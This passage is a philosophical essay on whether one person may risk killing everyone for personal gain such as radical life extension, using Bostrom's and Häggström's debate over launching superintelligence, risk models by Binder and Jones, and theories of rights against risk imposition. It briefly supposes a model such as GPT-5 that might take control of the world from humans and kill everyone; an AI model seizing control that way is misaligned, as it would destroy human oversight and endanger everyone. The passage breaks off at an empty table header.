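# Gambling with other people's lives for personal gain when a technology threatens everyone

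## The question and the terms it requires

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with actions that might cause harm, often ordinary ones such as driving or releasing factory emissions. One of its questions is whether a person may accept some chance of killing other people, perhaps all of them, in return for something she wants, such as a much longer life. The question could arise with any sufficiently powerful technology. Recent writers have raised it about artificial intelligence because some of them think a very capable AI could both end ageing and kill everybody.

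A much smaller bet has a similar structure. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine sitting in the back of a taxi with two close family members. The driver reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift for a ship and, annoyed at the delay, proposes to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline.

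Suppose a passenger has 40 years left to live, or about 14,600 days. A 1% chance of losing all of them is an average loss of 146 days, some 42,000 times the five minutes she would save. Measured in time alone, the jump would be worthwhile only if the risk of death were below about 1 in 4 million, because 40 years contain about 21 million minutes and she would save five. That figure is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which a bet stops being worthwhile by a stated measure. The measure here is the passenger's own time, with every minute valued equally. It leaves out her family, her fear, and whether the driver had any right to propose the jump.

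Häggström compares the taxi case with the decision Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, faced in August 2025 about whether to release GPT-5, the company's next model. The model might be a useful product for many millions of customers, but it might also be both able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, possibly killing everyone.

Häggström notes three differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI catastrophe. The stakes are far larger on both sides, since GPT-5 might do much more good than the driver's five minutes, and eight billion lives are at risk instead of four. And the driver asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives were at risk. Häggström concludes from these differences that Altman must show even more restraint than the driver. The difference in stakes supports this conclusion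 less clearly than the other two, because the possible benefit is larger as well as the possible loss, and whether that calls for more restraint depends on the ratio between them.

### The device and its two versions

Neither case isolates the question. The taxi's prize is trivial, and nobody expected GPT-5 to give one person a thousand years of life. Suppose instead that one person can switch on a device. If it works, it provides radical life extension, and she can expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. With probability p, it instead kills all 8 billion people at once, including her. Both life expectancies come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). He calculated the larger one by assuming that medicine could hold a person's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country.

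The two versions differ only in who receives the longer life. In the private-gain version, it is the user alone or a small group around her, and in the shared-gain version, it is everyone alive.

The two versions are the same bet for the user. If p is 1%, either one raises her expected remaining life from 40 years to 99% of 1,400, a gain of 1,346 years. A stranger who also has 40 years left gains the same 1,346 years from the shared-gain device, but the private-gain device cuts his expected remaining life by 146 days and gives him nothing in return. The taxi passenger has the same expected loss but gains five minutes. The stranger's break-even risk with the private-gain device is zero, because any p above zero makes his prospects worse.

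In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Sven Ove Hansson (2018) sorts the people concerned in a decision into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can hold several of these roles.

| Case | Who decides | Who may die | Who gains | Effect on another person's prospects, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | The driver, after asking | The four aboard | The four aboard | Loses 146 days, saves 5 minutes |
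| Device, private gain | The user | Everyone | The user or a small group | Loses 146 days |
| Device, shared gain | The user | Everyone | Everyone alive | Gains 1,346 years |

Much depends on whether the people exposed to the risk also benefit. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, contrasts two principles. The collectivist principle allows exposing a person to a risk if and only if a benefit to that person or to others outweighs it. The individualist principle requires that the benefit go to the person exposed. A shared-gain bet could satisfy either principle, but a private-gain bet can satisfy only the collectivist one, so defending it means weighing the user's gain against other people's losses. The two bets therefore need separate judgements, even though the user's own calculation is the same in both.

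Actual projects tend to involve both shared and personal gain. Bostrom's calculations cover the shared gain, but he notes that direct participants in a successful launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might get a disproportionate share of the profits and glory. An argument based on what everyone would gain does not justify risks that a developer takes for that extra share.

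### Risking oneself and risking others

Risk imposition means acting so that other people face a chance of harm they would not otherwise face from that source. A motorcyclist who jumps the rising bridge alone, with nobody underneath, risks only herself and so imposes no risk on others. The taxi driver does impose a risk, because he endangers others as well as himself. So does a bridge-keeper who raises the span too early to get home five minutes sooner, although he is safe in his booth and endangers only others. If the cars happen to stop in time, the bridge-keeper has imposed what philosophers call a pure risk, one that never turns into harm.

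The device is like the taxi in this respect, because its user dies with everyone else if it fails. If she were in a shelter that would survive the failure, she would be in the bridge-keeper's position. Sharing the danger gives a gambler a motive to be careful, but the other 8 billion people still have no say. The strength of that motive also depends on what she has to lose, and a user with two years left to live has little to lose.

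These distinctions disappear from a standard utilitarian calculation, which ranks actions by the total good and bad in their consequences. *Risk Ethics* points out that the calculation draws no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a serious danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, instead separates societal risks, such as those from liquefied natural gas plants, from individual ones, such as those of a fatty diet. She finds societal risks more ethically controversial because they tend to be imposed on people, who mostly choose individual risks more freely.

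### Counting what is at stake

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the device there are two outcomes:

expected value = (1 − p) × value of success + p × value of catastrophe

Expected deaths, the special case that counts only lives lost, are the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they do. For the device, that is 80 million at a 1% risk and 8,000 at a risk of one in a million. Häggström calculates the same 8,000 for an AI release with a one-in-a-million risk.

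The word "risk" can be ambiguous here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses, including a probability and an expectation value. A 1975 American study of reactor safety helped to establish the expectation value sense, which is now the standard technical meaning in many fields. A "1% risk" is a probability and does not specify how many people would die. The device kills either nobody or everybody, so an expected toll of 80 million deaths is an average, not a forecast. Treating a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths as exactly as bad as 80 million certain deaths already assumes a position on how to weigh very large disasters.

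The device also has a stated p, unlike real technologies. Decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or incomplete. Strictly, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes known probabilities as a simplification, one that works well for a component with a long record of failures and much less well for experts' guesses about a new one. Fixing p lets us ask what would be acceptable if people knew the odds, but it does not provide the odds for AI.

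Baseline risk is the danger people face even if nobody takes the bet. In the taxi it is close to nothing, because the ship passes and the bridge comes down again. For the device it is large, because everyone alive will eventually die of something. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. At that rate, 80 million expected deaths equal about 470 days of ordinary deaths. This comparison matters for the shared-gain device, which would prevent most of those ordinary deaths if it worked. The private-gain device would leave the baseline risk unchanged for nearly everyone and add p to it.

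A judgement can also be ex ante, based on each person's prospects before the event, or ex post, based on how people fare once the outcome is known. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a single very heavy transport unless somebody reinforces it first. Nobody does, and the bridge holds. No one is harmed ex post, even though the people on the bridge faced even odds of a collapse ex ante. Under a theory based only on actual outcomes, the decision not to reinforce the bridge is right, which runs against common moral intuition.

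Häggström's historical example is the same kind of gamble, with everyone's life at stake. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some uncertainty remained among the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and reported that ignition was very unlikely, but still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, but the people who ordered the test did not know that then.

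The last two terms concern whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because it is better or worse for particular people, and Bostrom restricts these to people who exist now. On an impersonal view, possible future people count as well. The device's stakes differ between the two views. If only the living matter, failure kills 8 billion people, and success in the shared-gain version gives 8 billion people an enormous benefit. If future people matter too, failure also prevents the existence of everyone who would have come afterwards, none of whom had any part in the bet.

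### Good for me, best overall, permissible

Someone who defends a gamble of this kind may be claiming that it is good for her, that it is best overall, or that she may take it. The first is a claim of prudence and concerns only her own interests. The second ranks the expected results for everyone who counts. The third is a claim of permission and concerns what she may do to other people, which a ranking of results may or may not settle.

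A choice that is prudent for one actor can be worse overall, even when everyone cares only about survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers when to launch a superintelligent system that grows safer with time, while other dangers threaten humanity in the meantime. Suppose the system's risk of causing extinction falls by about 10% a year and the other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. Humanity then does best to wait until the system's risk is down to roughly 1%. But a single person or government is usually more likely to perish in a given year than humanity is. By the same formula, an actor that puts its own yearly danger at 1% does best for its own survival by launching once the system's risk is about 9%, which is too early for everyone else.

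Whether an act is best overall and whether it is permissible are also different questions. If the private-gain device has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person outside the group of beneficiaries loses 146 days in expectation, or about 3.2 billion years of life across 8 billion people. Each beneficiary gains 1,346 years, so the total turns positive once the group reaches about 2.4 million people, or 0.03% of humanity. Switching on the device would then be better measured by life-years, but it would also carry 80 million expected deaths, nearly all of them among people who stood to gain nothing. Someone who considers only total life-years will call it the right choice, while someone who thinks people have claims against being used in this way will want to know more than the total. The motorcyclist is the opposite case, because her jump is foolish by her own standards, yet many people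 would say she is free to make it.

The argument between Häggström and Bostrom depends partly on which of these claims is at issue. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates what would be prudent for people now alive, and he states that no policy follows from the calculation by itself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to the paper's restriction to living people and its narrow concern with their own well-being, and he complains that it does not discuss consent. He also suspects that the caveats will let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation after readers have absorbed it. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct all things considered. He wrote that it might be one component of a more plausible view, and that analysing one element at a time may help if ethics is complicated. So by his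 own account, showing that the bet is prudent for everyone alive would not settle whether it is best overall or whether anyone may take it.

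## When the bet is good for the person who takes it

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is unlike playing Russian roulette, although several writers have compared the two, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, while nobody alive today is safe from death. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die within a few decades if nobody builds it.

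Bostrom prefers to compare the bet to surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, she might live several more months, with a small but growing chance of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation is far more likely to kill her that day than going without it, but if it works she gets many more years in better health. Whether and when she should have it depends on her tolerance for risk, how much she cares about distant years, how good those years would be, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available later. Bostrom models each of these factors in turn.

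### The 97% result

Suppose a person can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and that launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone at once. If she wants the longest life she can get on average, launching is better for her than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x can be as high as about 97%. At a 90% risk of immediate death, her expected remaining life is 140 years, three and a half times what she has now.

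The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of the two lifespans. It would be the same for a heart patient with six months to live if the operation offered her 17 and a half years. It would also be the same for a Russian roulette player with 40 years left if the prize were 1,400 years of life. Even with five of six chambers loaded, she would get 233 years on average, so by this measure she should play. The case for surgery over roulette therefore depends on the size of the prize and on how bad things are without it.

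The general formula allows for a change in the quality of life as well as its length. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m1 the chance afterwards, and let q0 and q1 be weights for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now beats never launching when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

A constant yearly risk of death m means a life expectancy of 1/m years, so 40 years corresponds to a risk of 2.5% a year and 1,400 years to about 0.07%. With equal quality weights, the formula again gives a limit of 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure, the limit would drop to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

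In these formulas, x is the chance that everyone dies, which may be lower than the chance of building a system with the wrong goals. Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, since such a system might not kill everyone. That holds only if the survivors also get the long lives, which is a lot to expect from a system whose goals conflict with theirs.

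### How long to wait

A patient who may get a better surgeon next year has a third option besides surgery now and no surgery. Bostrom's timing model adds it by letting the risk of catastrophe fall as safety research advances. If the risk today is p0 and it shrinks at a continuous rate r, a person's expected remaining life with a launch after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

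The first part is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[ p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. Waiting the first year cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, which gains her 5% of 1,400 years, or 70 years. She also has a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing a launch worth 700 years on average, an expected loss of 17.5 years, so she should wait. Each later 10% cut removes fewer percentage points, and she loses more by missing the launch as its prospects improve. The gain and loss are equal, at about 27 years each, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, which happens after about 9.4 years. Waiting that long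 raises her expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

The 18.6% equals (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), so it does not depend on the starting risk. Someone who starts at 95% should wait about 15.5 years and launch at the same 18.6%, and someone who starts below 18.6% should launch at once. Very fast and very slow progress both favour an earlier launch, and the longest waits come in between. If a 50% risk fell by only 1% a year, she should launch immediately, because she would gain almost nothing by waiting. If it halved every year, she should wait a little under four years and launch at about 3%.

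Binder's 2021 model uses nearly the same formula. Its acceptable launch risk is the yearly background danger divided by the sum of that danger and r, which gives the limits of about 1% for humanity and 9% for a selfish actor. Bostrom's model uses a person's ordinary yearly chance of dying from any cause, 2.5%, which gives a limit of nearly 19%. On these numbers, someone who cares only about her own survival would accept about twenty times the launch risk that is best for humanity's survival.

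Binder also found that safety research can increase the danger to humanity by prompting a selfish actor to launch sooner. Suppose a system has a 12% risk of causing extinction, so even the selfish actor with the 9% limit waits. A new safety technique then lowers the risk to 8%, and that actor launches. Humanity faces an 8% chance of extinction, when a few more years of waiting would have brought it much lower.

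The 2.5% annual death rate in Bostrom's model needs checking, because the length of the wait depends heavily on it. In a population of 8 billion, it means 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The model's rate is higher because it gives everyone a constant risk of death, whereas real people's risk stays low for decades and then rises sharply. With 0.8% in the formula, the best wait in the worked case is about 20 years and the launch risk is about 6%. The right answer for people now alive lies between the two results, since their death rate will rise as they age. The 97% figure doesn't change, because it depends only on average lifespans.

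The simple model also assumes steady safety progress, which Bostrom doubts. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after a deployable system exists, when they can study the system itself and use its abilities to help, and then to see diminishing returns after a year or so. In many of the scenarios he calculates under this assumption, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, the developer does not know the system's true risk and tests it periodically, launching early if the tests go well and holding back if it keeps failing.

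### What distant years are worth

So far a year of life in the 2900s has counted as much as next year. Many people value later years less, and economists model this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the rate Bostrom calls medium, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 undiscounted years, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. This shrinks the prize from 35 times the stake to less than twice it, and lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%. In the timing example, the best wait grows to about 11.3 years and the launch risk drops to 15.1%.

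Discounting can also shorten the best wait. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, an impatient person would want the better years to start soon. At the same 3% rate, the best wait would fall to about 6.7 years, with a launch risk of nearly 25%.

A separate adjustment accounts for extra years adding less value to a life that is already long. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He models this reluctance with a utility function from economics in which the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power 1 − γ. Extra years lose value faster when γ is larger. Studies in health economics suggest a γ between about 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times a life of 40 instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk without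 discounting falls from 97% to about 93%.

This is a mild correction. A person with a γ of 0.26 would turn down the coin flip but would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their lifespan, which seems reckless for anyone in good health. The estimates also come from questions about lives of ordinary length, and no respondent could know from experience what a tenth century of life is like.

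The table applies both adjustments to the choice between launching now and never launching. It assumes that a person has 40 years left to live without the launch and that quality of life does not change.

| How the person values her years | Break-even risk if success gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 97% | 33% |
| Diminishing value, γ = 0.26 | 93% | 26% |
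| 3% discount a year | 44% | 15% |
| Both | 35% | 11% |

Even the lowest of these risks, 11%, is a very large chance of dying, so Bostrom is right that a self-interested person might accept high risks under a wide range of assumptions. But the highest is 97%, and how much risk a person would accept depends mostly on how much she cares about a future centuries away.

### Money buys less risk than years do

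A successful launch might make people rich as well as long-lived. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, working paper 2023, journal article 2024) weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. In its first model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones calls his extinction rates "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or about six times what that person consumes in a year. In the model, another year of AI is worth the risk as long as this ratio stays below ten, which is the growth rate divided by the extinction rate.

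The ratio rises as people get richer, since they have more to live for and less use for another dollar. How soon it reaches ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with γ, which differs from Bostrom's γ because it applies to spending rather than years. With a γ of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, when consumption will have grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction will be one in three. With a γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and an accumulated risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it should not start at all.

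Jones's second model is closer to the device, because the whole risk comes at once. With a γ of 2, a rise in growth from 2% a year to 10% justifies a risk of at most 4.9%. Even infinite consumption, available immediately, justifies at most 7.1%, because with that γ there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, however much a person spends. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the maximum justified risk in the fast-growth case rises from 4.9% to 29%. Longer lives are measured "in the same units" as the risk, as Jones puts it, and the ceiling on how good each year can be does not limit the benefit of adding more years.

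Most of the 29% comes from longevity. In Bostrom's discounted formula, with Jones's effective discount rate of 1%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200 gives a break-even risk of 25% even with no economic growth. For someone who already lives comfortably, the self-interested case for a large gamble therefore depends almost entirely on life extension, and it is much weaker if a developer can promise only abundance.

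Jones cautions that his model leaves out investment in safety, which might lower the risk before anyone has to take it. He also cautions that it treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying either way, but many people think extinction is worse.

Jones addressed the first omission in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Official American valuations of life imply that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be justified even if future generations counted for nothing. Even if a bet is worth taking at any risk below 97%, it is much better at 5%, so a purely selfish gambler has good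 reason to pay to lower the risk before taking it.

### Would the winner really get 1,400 years?

Bostrom regards his lifespan estimate of 1,400 years as conservative, because most deaths among 20-year-olds have external causes such as accidents, which superintelligence might also reduce. A longer lifespan would push the break-even risk even closer to 100% without discounting, but with a 3% discount rate, even an endless life would raise it only from 44% to 45%.

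The more doubtful assumption is that a launch that does not kill everyone gives everyone the treatment. A safe system could still fail to cure ageing, or the cure could come too late for a particular person or cost more than she has. Suppose a safe launch gives her only a 10% chance of the 1,400 years and otherwise leaves her with her 40. Her expected life after a safe launch is then 176 years, and her break-even risk is 77% instead of 97%. If the chance is 1%, the break-even risk is 25%. The formula also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to a system or to the people who control it. Including them would lower the break-even risk further.

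People might also live longer than 40 more years without superintelligence. If medicine could extend life just as much, m0 would equal m1 and the break-even risk would be zero, unless superintelligence also made life better. Bostrom considers a milder case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, because fewer people would die during that wait than die in ten years now. He models such breakthroughs but does not estimate how likely they are.

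Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it makes a person no better off. If so, a 30-year-old who was sure to reach 70 anyway would gain nothing from extra centuries, and only a better quality of life could justify any risk to her. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which the technology is supposed to remove if it succeeds. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that people still value life past 70, but it concerns months at the end of a normal lifespan, so it is only weak evidence about the value of living for centuries.

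### People want more than years

Häggström objects to the whole method of counting. He writes that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, she would most likely be incredulous and refuse to take the question seriously, rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the calculation could reply that people are confused about what they really want, and that the calculation identifies it for them. Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism. He does not oppose every kind, but he opposes one that offers people radical life extension with a 95% chance that everyone dies.

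His prediction is a guess, as he cites no survey. People who refuse to name a figure don't necessarily want zero risk, since they still drive to work. But their refusal may also reflect something the model leaves out. Most people want their children to outlive them and their work to be of use to somebody. Those hopes can survive an ordinary death at 75, but not one in which everyone else dies too. In the model, the two deaths differ only in the number of years lost.

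Bostrom expects people's concerns for one another to roughly cancel out. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a grandchild might prefer an earlier one for her grandmother's sake. This is plausible when the gain is shared, at least for concern about living people. If a woman values her son's years as much as her own, and each has 40 years to lose and 1,400 to gain, counting his years doubles both sides of the inequality, so the 97% figure doesn't change.

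The people she loves lose their 40 years if the private-gain device fails and gain nothing if it works. If she values the years of each of ten such people as highly as her own, her break-even risk drops from 97% to 76%. With a hundred such people, it drops to 25%. A private bet on this scale is prudent mainly for someone who cares about very few people.

Häggström replies that he cares about future generations, and the cancelling-out argument covers only people alive today. Even modest concern for future generations makes a large difference in the worked case. Suppose a woman would give up a tenth of her own expected life to make it likelier that humanity survives her. She could then wait about 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 18.6%. The wait that is best for her alone is therefore much shorter than the one she would choose, even leaving aside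 what she owes to others.

### What prudence leaves undecided

Bostrom lists many limits to his results besides the restriction to people now alive. The models cover only what he calls "mundane" considerations and exclude, for example, the moral status of digital minds. The best launch date also differs from person to person, and is generally sooner for the old and the ill. He treats the launch as if someone could choose the year. Nobody has that control, and an attempt to delay might backfire, for instance by driving the work into secret or military programmes. This is partly why he draws no policy from the calculations.

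The surgery comparison also leaves out the risk to other people. A heart patient risks only her own life and can refuse the operation, while the device endangers people who cannot refuse. Using it raises the user's life expectancy at any risk below 97%, whether the gain is shared or private. At a 90% risk, switching on the private-gain device would raise her expected remaining life from 40 years to 140 and cut a stranger's from 40 to four. The inequality counts only her own expected years, so it cannot settle whether she may do that to him.

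## Why exposing others to risk needs a justification

Suppose the user switches on the private-gain device, which has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and it works. She gets her long life, nobody dies, and nobody else ever learns what she did. The stranger whose life she risked is no worse off than before, so if she wronged him, it must be for some reason other than the outcome.

Philosophers usually study this problem in a smaller case. In Martin Smith's version, from *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. Smith thinks the man infringed the sleeper's rights, because no amount of fun could justify the act, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could fairly punish him for it. But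 the familiar right not to be harmed doesn't seem to cover the case, since the sleeper wasn't harmed.

### Is the risk itself a harm?

One explanation is that the sleeper was harmed after all. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) reports that the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein separates "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms". Her example is an aeroplane with a neglected engine. The passengers would prefer to be in the group of people who fly in sound planes, but the negligent operator puts them in the group who fly in defective ones. On her view, this harms them by frustrating their preference, even if they land safely.

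Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) had already considered an argument of this kind in *The Realm of Rights*. People would often rather have a bruise for certain than face a small chance of death, so facing a risk can seem worse than suffering a minor harm. Thomson replies that this doesn't make the risk a harm. She sees no reason to think she would have harmed a man by playing Russian roulette on him if the gun didn't kill him and he never found out.

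Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, gives a reason to agree with her. Suppose a toxin in a factory gives a quarter of the exposed workers a lung disease. As Steigleder explains Perry's argument, the 25% describes the group. Each worker either has the traits that let the toxin make him ill or lacks them, and a worker who lacks them suffers no part of the disease. Similarly, once the cylinder stops, the bullet is either in line with the barrel or it isn't.

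The appeal to preferences also fails to explain some cases. The operator wrongs a baby on the defective plane, who has no preferences about engines, and a thrill-seeker, who may prefer a bad one. Also, unlike the size of a real injury, the size of the risk depends on which group we place a passenger in. Half of those who fly in defective planes might die, but far fewer of those who fly on Thursdays, and the same passenger belongs to both groups.

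If the device user announced her plan, she might terrify billions of people. Fear is a harm on any account, so this would be a serious objection to the plan. But fear can't be what makes a secret gamble wrong, and if it were the only objection, she could avoid it by not announcing the plan.

### Does it take away safe options?

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek agrees that risk is not a material harm. He compares imposing a risk to setting a trap on someone's path. The person can no longer walk there safely, even if he never steps in the trap. Oberdiek relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that autonomy, or directing one's own life, requires an adequate range of acceptable options. On this view, the sleeper lost the option of lying safely in his own bed, whether or not he knew it.

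This account explains the secrecy of the case well, but it fits other cases badly. If a stranger sets a trap on one of someone's ten good paths to work, that person still has a varied choice, but the stranger has wronged him. The stranger also wrongs a baby who crawls towards the trap, though the baby has no self-directed life to restrict. And if the mere possibility of harm removes the safe option, a trap that works one time in 200 restricts a person as much as one that works half the time.

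The objection about other paths is weaker in the case of the device, because nobody can move out of its range. But a device that gives its result at once removes everyone's safe options only for an instant, and that brief loss of freedom can hardly be the main thing wrong with gambling with all their lives. Oberdiek's account applies better to a danger that lasts for years, which people must consider when deciding whether to have children or save for old age.

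### Does it show disregard for the person?

The roulette player also treated the sleeper's life as worth less than a moment's amusement. Steigleder follows Immanuel Kant and Alan Gewirth in holding that every person has a dignity that limits what others may do to her, and in that tradition such disregard is a serious wrong. The player showed it by pulling the trigger, even if the gun didn't fire and the sleeper never woke up.

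Motive cannot be the whole explanation, however. Smith imagines a player whose toaster is broken and who is offered a slice of toast if he plays roulette on the sleeper. He just wants toast and has no wish to endanger anybody, but his act is hardly better than before. Conversely, a man who switches on his toaster only because it might burn down his neighbour's house has an ugly state of mind, but it would be outrageous to break his fingers to stop him. Like the player who wants toast, the device user bears nobody ill will, and would much prefer that everyone live.

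Disregard is better understood as accepting a serious danger to someone else without a good enough reason. Thomson similarly suggests that playing roulette on the man was wrong because it imposed a high risk of harm on him and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. She does not think she needs to add that he had a right not to be exposed to that risk.

This explanation is the most convincing. It covers babies, people who are asleep and people with plenty of other options. It also fits what most people would say the player did wrong, which is that he could have killed somebody. But it means that pointing out the danger isn't enough to show that using the device is wrong, because the user may have a good enough reason.

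### The paralysis problem

Many philosophers want to give people at risk a right, because a right is supposed to protect a person even when others would gain from overriding it. The simplest right of this kind covers every risk, however small. Thomson calls the claim that we have it the Risk Thesis. Combined with a strict view of rights, it leads to an absurd conclusion:

1. Everyone has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on her.
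2. Almost everything people do imposes some risk of harm on somebody.
3. So almost everything people do infringes somebody's right.
4. It is always wrong to infringe a right.
5. So almost everything people do is wrong.

Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, because a person who accepted the conclusion could hardly do anything. She could not drive to work or even make toast, since making toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour, though Smith puts the chance of that on the order of one in billions. In Thomson's example, a man clears his land by throwing a log into the highway. A neighbour who walks there every morning might trip over it, but so might someone now in Hong Kong who changes his plans and flies in. Thomson would rather avoid a theory on which the man infringes the rights of everyone who could have reached that road.

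The problem is especially hard for Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), because he comes close to accepting premise 4. Smith reports that Nozick thought it impermissible to infringe one person's right even to prevent a larger number of infringements, though he allowed a possible exception for averting "catastrophic moral horror". He separated Russian roulette from mining, running trains and driving by pointing out that roulette has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives.

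Smith doubts that normality in this sense matters. Making toast would be just as acceptable if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and the deadly lottery in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery* isn't excused by being an old village custom. His objection matters for new technologies, which are never a normal part of life at first. If familiarity made risks permissible, a dangerous machine would become easier to justify just because people had got used to it. Value for society is a more plausible test, but it requires us to weigh benefits again, which rights are meant to limit.

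### Ignoring small risks

One way to escape paralysis is to weaken premise 1, so that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Making toast would then infringe nobody's right. Thomson calls this the High-Risk Thesis and asks how high the threshold should be. It would have to depend on the severity of the harm as well as its probability, because a one-in-ten chance of death is much worse than a one-in-ten chance of a bruise. But the log in the road could cause a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no single harm whose probability we could compare with a threshold.

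It is also odd for a right against risk to cover only risks above a certain size, since stealing a hairpin infringes a property right just as stealing a car does. Unless defenders of a threshold have an independent reason for where they set it, they may simply be choosing one that permits the activities they already accept.

Even a precise threshold goes wrong in some cases. Suppose the roulette player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000. If the threshold is 1 in 500,000, the player infringes no right, but it is still wrong for him to do this for fun.

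Smith also discusses a man with a toxic chemical to dump. If he puts it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmed. If he puts it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If imposing a risk is an infringement only above a threshold between those figures, then dumping the chemical in the pond is an infringement but dumping it in the river is not, even though it would have about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

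A device with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would also fall below the threshold, despite its 8,000 expected deaths. Unlike in the river case, the chance that anyone dies at all is still only one in a million. But in both cases, a limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people are at risk.

Smith's own solution is to measure a risk by how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for the harm to happen. He calls this "normic" risk, and it is high if the harm could happen without any special explanation. If the sleeper died in the game with 100,000 revolvers, nobody would need a special explanation, since the bullet had to be in some chamber and that one was as normal as any other. A death from making toast would need a good deal of explaining, such as faulty wiring, something flammable nearby and a cook who had left the house. Smith proposes that people have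 a right against high normic risks. On this view, a risk is negligible if the harm would happen only in abnormal circumstances, so a tiny probability isn't enough to make a risk negligible.

The table compares the three versions of the right. The last column is about a hypothetical device that runs an internal lottery and kills everyone one time in a million.

| People have a right against | Making toast | Roulette with 100,000 revolvers | Device with a one-in-a-million lottery |
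|---|---|---|---|
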